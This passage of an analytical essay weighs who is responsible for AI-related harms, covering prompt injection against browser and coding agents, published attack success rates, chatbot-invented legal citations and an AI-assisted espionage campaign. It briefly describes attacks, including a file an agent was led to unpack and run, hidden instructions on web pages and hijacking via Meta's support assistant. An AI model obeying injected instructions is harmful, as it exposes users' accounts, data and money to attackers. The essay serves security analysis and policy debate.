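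Anthropic, like OpenAI, released a browser agent with such a warning. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the company called the problem "far from" solved and said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. In the same post, it announced that its browser extension was now available to everyone on its Max plan. Microsoft tells designers to expect some injections to succeed, and in April 2026 Google predicted that attacks on the web would become more common and more sophisticated.

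Premises 1 and 2 are therefore true of Atlas. A specific candidate for premise 3 is that OpenAI could have released the browser with only the logged-out mode. That would have kept an attacker out of people's email, though a malicious page could still have misled the agent about, say, which product to buy. Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz also identified access as the main problem, saying that these browsers tend to combine "moderate autonomy with very high access", according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*.

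Premise 4 is unproven. No theft through Atlas seems to be publicly documented, so there is no known harm yet to weigh against the benefits. The release is good evidence of what a developer knew, but it does not yet show that the decision to deploy hurt anyone.

### The case for releasing anyway

Companies have a serious defence of such releases, starting with the benefits. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes. Teams that adopt a new feature early may already have been more productive, so the feature probably explains only part of the difference. Willison, who has less of a stake in the product, gives a smaller example. He deeply distrusts browser agents, but when he couldn't find an old setting on his website, Claude's extension found it in under two minutes while he watched it closely.

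Companies can also limit the damage by releasing a product in stages. Anthropic first offered its browser extension as a research preview and widened access after improving it. Anthropic reported that its internal attacker succeeded in 10.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and in 1.4% against Opus 4.5 with the new ones. The attacker succeeded in 7.6% of attempts against Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards, so most of the improvement came from the new safeguards.

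Deploying a system can reveal attacks that laboratory testing would miss. OpenAI runs its agent centrally, so it can watch for new attacks across its users and then protect them all at once. Willison liked this part of Stuckey's plan. Central monitoring doesn't protect the first victims, but it gives attackers less time to use each new attack.

By the summer of 2026, companies could also cite much lower attack success rates. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. In a public challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to get it to reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded.

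The last part of the defence is that people don't behave perfectly without these products either. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with every permission check switched off. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is rough, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Still, a company that insists on constant approval may drive its users to switch off every check.

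Each part of this defence has limits. The zero in 720 came from attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that worked about 80% of the time. The attack got the agent to unpack a file and run a program that loaded malicious code from it. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't strictly prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker, though the malicious code still ran.

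The benefit of learning from use is also uncertain. OpenAI's own automated attacker, not the public, found the attacks that prompted its December update, so OpenAI might have found them before launch by testing for longer. Tech Digest reported that a spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful attacks. More data doesn't always help, either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may mostly repeat the same one.

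On balance, the defence is convincing for an agent that works in a restricted environment on tasks the user can undo. It is much weaker for an agent that can send money or read other people's messages, because the people harmed by its failures may have had no say in the release.

### Explanations that combine the two

Missing knowledge and the decision to deploy are linked, because the same incentives affect both research and releases. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing, and a market that rewards being first gives companies a reason to ship before they have finished testing. OpenAI used a large amount of computing power on GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and this greatly improved resistance to direct injection. If developers had used as much for similar work in 2023, they might have gained some of the missing knowledge earlier, though models may not yet have been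 capable enough to make good automated attackers.

Rehberger explains differently why companies accept a risk they know about. He borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, but came to accept it because those flights ended safely. Rehberger thinks AI companies are making the same mistake by letting unreliable output trigger important actions because nothing went wrong last time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his warning that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

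Some Claude Code users' behaviour fits this description. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had created standing permissions for commands, many of them broad enough to let the agent run nearly any code. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each of these users had presumably approved many requests without trouble.

The comparison with NASA fits the developers less well. NASA had a standard for the shuttle's seals and gradually departed from it, but there was never an agreed standard for how often an AI browser may follow injected instructions. Developers have also published the risk and reduced it rather than letting it fade from view. A long period without a disaster is also some evidence of safety, provided that attackers were trying. Willison predicted a "challenger disaster" in coding agent security for 2026, though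 he wrote in August that he would dearly like to be proved wrong.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A person would refuse, or at least ask the manager. They blame training choices for a language model's overconfidence and eagerness to please, and poor engineering for its failure to stop when something seems odd, but they think resisting injection requires fundamental advances in science. On this account, a developer could have fixed some of the causes of an incident even if nobody could have fixed them all.

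They also suggest that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. They advise a restaurant to choose fast and secure, using a model trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager. This is useful advice for deployers, but the paper offers no proof that an agent can't be all three. They call injection unsolvable in one paragraph and admit in the next that they don't know whether anyone could build a model immune to it. In July, after the results for Opus 5, Schneier (*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026) still considered prevention impossible in the general case but thought that developers were "getting much better" at blocking specific attacks.

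In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether the missing knowledge is about models at all. They point out that a phishing email looks like any other email. The harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The espionage campaign is a good example, because more research on refusals would not have let Claude determine whether its users had permission to test a company's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor expected misuse to be far easier to detect afterwards, from an account's whole record, which is how Anthropic found the spies.

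They add that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less to prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of their points but argues against ruling out improvements to the model. Later results support the reply, because models now differ so much in resistance to injection that the choice of model can matter as much as how the deployer sets up the product.

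### Court cases after the warnings

The publicity around *Mata* was a rough test of whether lawyers filed invented citations because they didn't know that chatbots make things up. News of the case spread in the summer of 2023, and professional bodies began to issue warnings. If ignorance had been the only cause, the number of cases should have fallen.

By Vaquill AI's count, US cases involving lawyers instead rose from 4 in 2023 to 361 in the first nine months of 2026. That is a rate of about 480 a year, 120 times the 2023 figure.

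But wider use of AI and better detection also raise the count. If lawyers' use of AI grew tenfold and the chance that a fabrication ended up in Charlotin's database grew twelvefold, those two changes would explain the whole increase, even if lawyers checked as carefully as before. Both figures are conceivable, because few people were looking for such cases in 2023. Better models should have reduced the number of cases, but they may also have increased it by inspiring more trust.

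The warnings were not enough, though the increase might have been steeper without them. Hundreds of lawyers filed false citations after their profession had discussed the problem for two or three years. The firm in *LNU v. Blanche* evidently knew of the danger, since it said it had banned AI. By 2026, few of the lawyers' cases came from ignorance, and more came from a rushed or careless decision not to read the sources.

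A court could measure the trend properly by drawing briefs at random from each year and checking every citation, and software could do most of the checking. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case, the court would need about 4,700 briefs from each of two years to have a good chance of detecting that the rate had halved.

### Harm after models became more resistant

Models' resistance to prompt injection improved sharply in 2026, but awareness of the problem changed less because developers had already known about it for years. If weak models were the main cause of harm, harm should have fallen as resistance improved.

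Known harm was very low to begin with, so it could hardly fall. The attack on Cline in February is the only well-documented criminal case, and one event can't show a trend. Lists of incidents don't help much, because they include events that harmed nobody. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), for example, lists a laboratory demonstration among AI safety incidents.

Attempted attacks are easier to count, and they seem to be rising. Google searched a web archive, which adds two to three billion pages a month, for hidden instructions aimed at AI. The number it considered malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were crude, and many looked like pranks or experiments. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search could find only familiar kinds of wording.

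*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Some were meant to promote a business or influence hiring software, while others only told AI programs to leave the site's content alone. In tests of 13 models on such text, smaller models complied up to 8% of the time. Many products run on small, cheap models, so the results for the best models overstate how much safer the average user has become.

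Successful attacks can increase even as models get better at resisting them. If the number of malicious injections kept growing by 32% every three months, it would triple in a year. The success rate of a single attempt fell from 0.5% with Opus 4.8 to 0.2% with Opus 5. Three times as many attacks at 40% of the old success rate would produce 20% more successes. Criminals may also be getting better at these attacks. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection.

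As models become safer, developers also deploy them more widely. Anthropic wrote that the better results for Opus 4.5 had informed its decision to offer the browser extension to more people. This is reasonable, but total harm can stay the same as use grows, even if each task becomes safer. No developer seems to publish the number of successful attacks per million tasks, which is needed to tell whether better models reduce harm.

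One case from 2026 suggests that some harm would have continued even with much better models. Hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to a new email address. They made the request openly, and Willison thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. Meta had connected the assistant to a system that could complete the account recovery process. Ordinary software could have required proof of ownership before changing the address, regardless of the model's reply.

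### Whose decision mattered

Several people's decisions usually contribute to a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that places responsibility on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost.

In *Mata*, OpenAI could have prevented the harm by not releasing ChatGPT or by blocking legal questions, but millions of people would have lost a useful product. Schwartz could have prevented it by looking up the cases, which would have taken only a few minutes. OpenAI knew more about hallucination than he did, and a clearer warning beside each citation might have helped. But Schwartz already had reason to doubt *Varghese*, because he had searched for it and failed to find it before he relied on it.

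With EchoLeak, by contrast, Microsoft could close the gaps for everyone, while customers could protect themselves only by giving up much of what Copilot did for them. Nobody is known to have lost data, so the table entry describes the theft that the flaw would have allowed.

The espionage campaign is the hardest to classify. The attackers chose to commit a crime, and neither test makes their decision less important. Of the other parties, Anthropic had the most control over how the attackers used Claude. It could have checked who was asking for security work or looked for suspicious patterns sooner. The organisations that lost data might also have kept the attackers out with better security, but Anthropic's account has too little detail about them to judge.

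| Case | Same release, with a reliable remedy for the failure | Same knowledge, with a different decision | Whose decision mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Harm prevented | Harm prevented, if the lawyers had looked up the cases | Schwartz's, and LoDuca's in signing the filing |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Probably no difference, because the answer seems to have been prewritten | Harm prevented, if the airline had compared the answer with its own policy | Air Canada's |
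| EchoLeak | Attack prevented | This version prevented, if Copilot had not loaded outside images | Microsoft's |
| Espionage campaign | Claude's part prevented, but perhaps not the break-ins | Probably fewer break-ins, with identity checks or earlier detection | The attackers', then Anthropic's |
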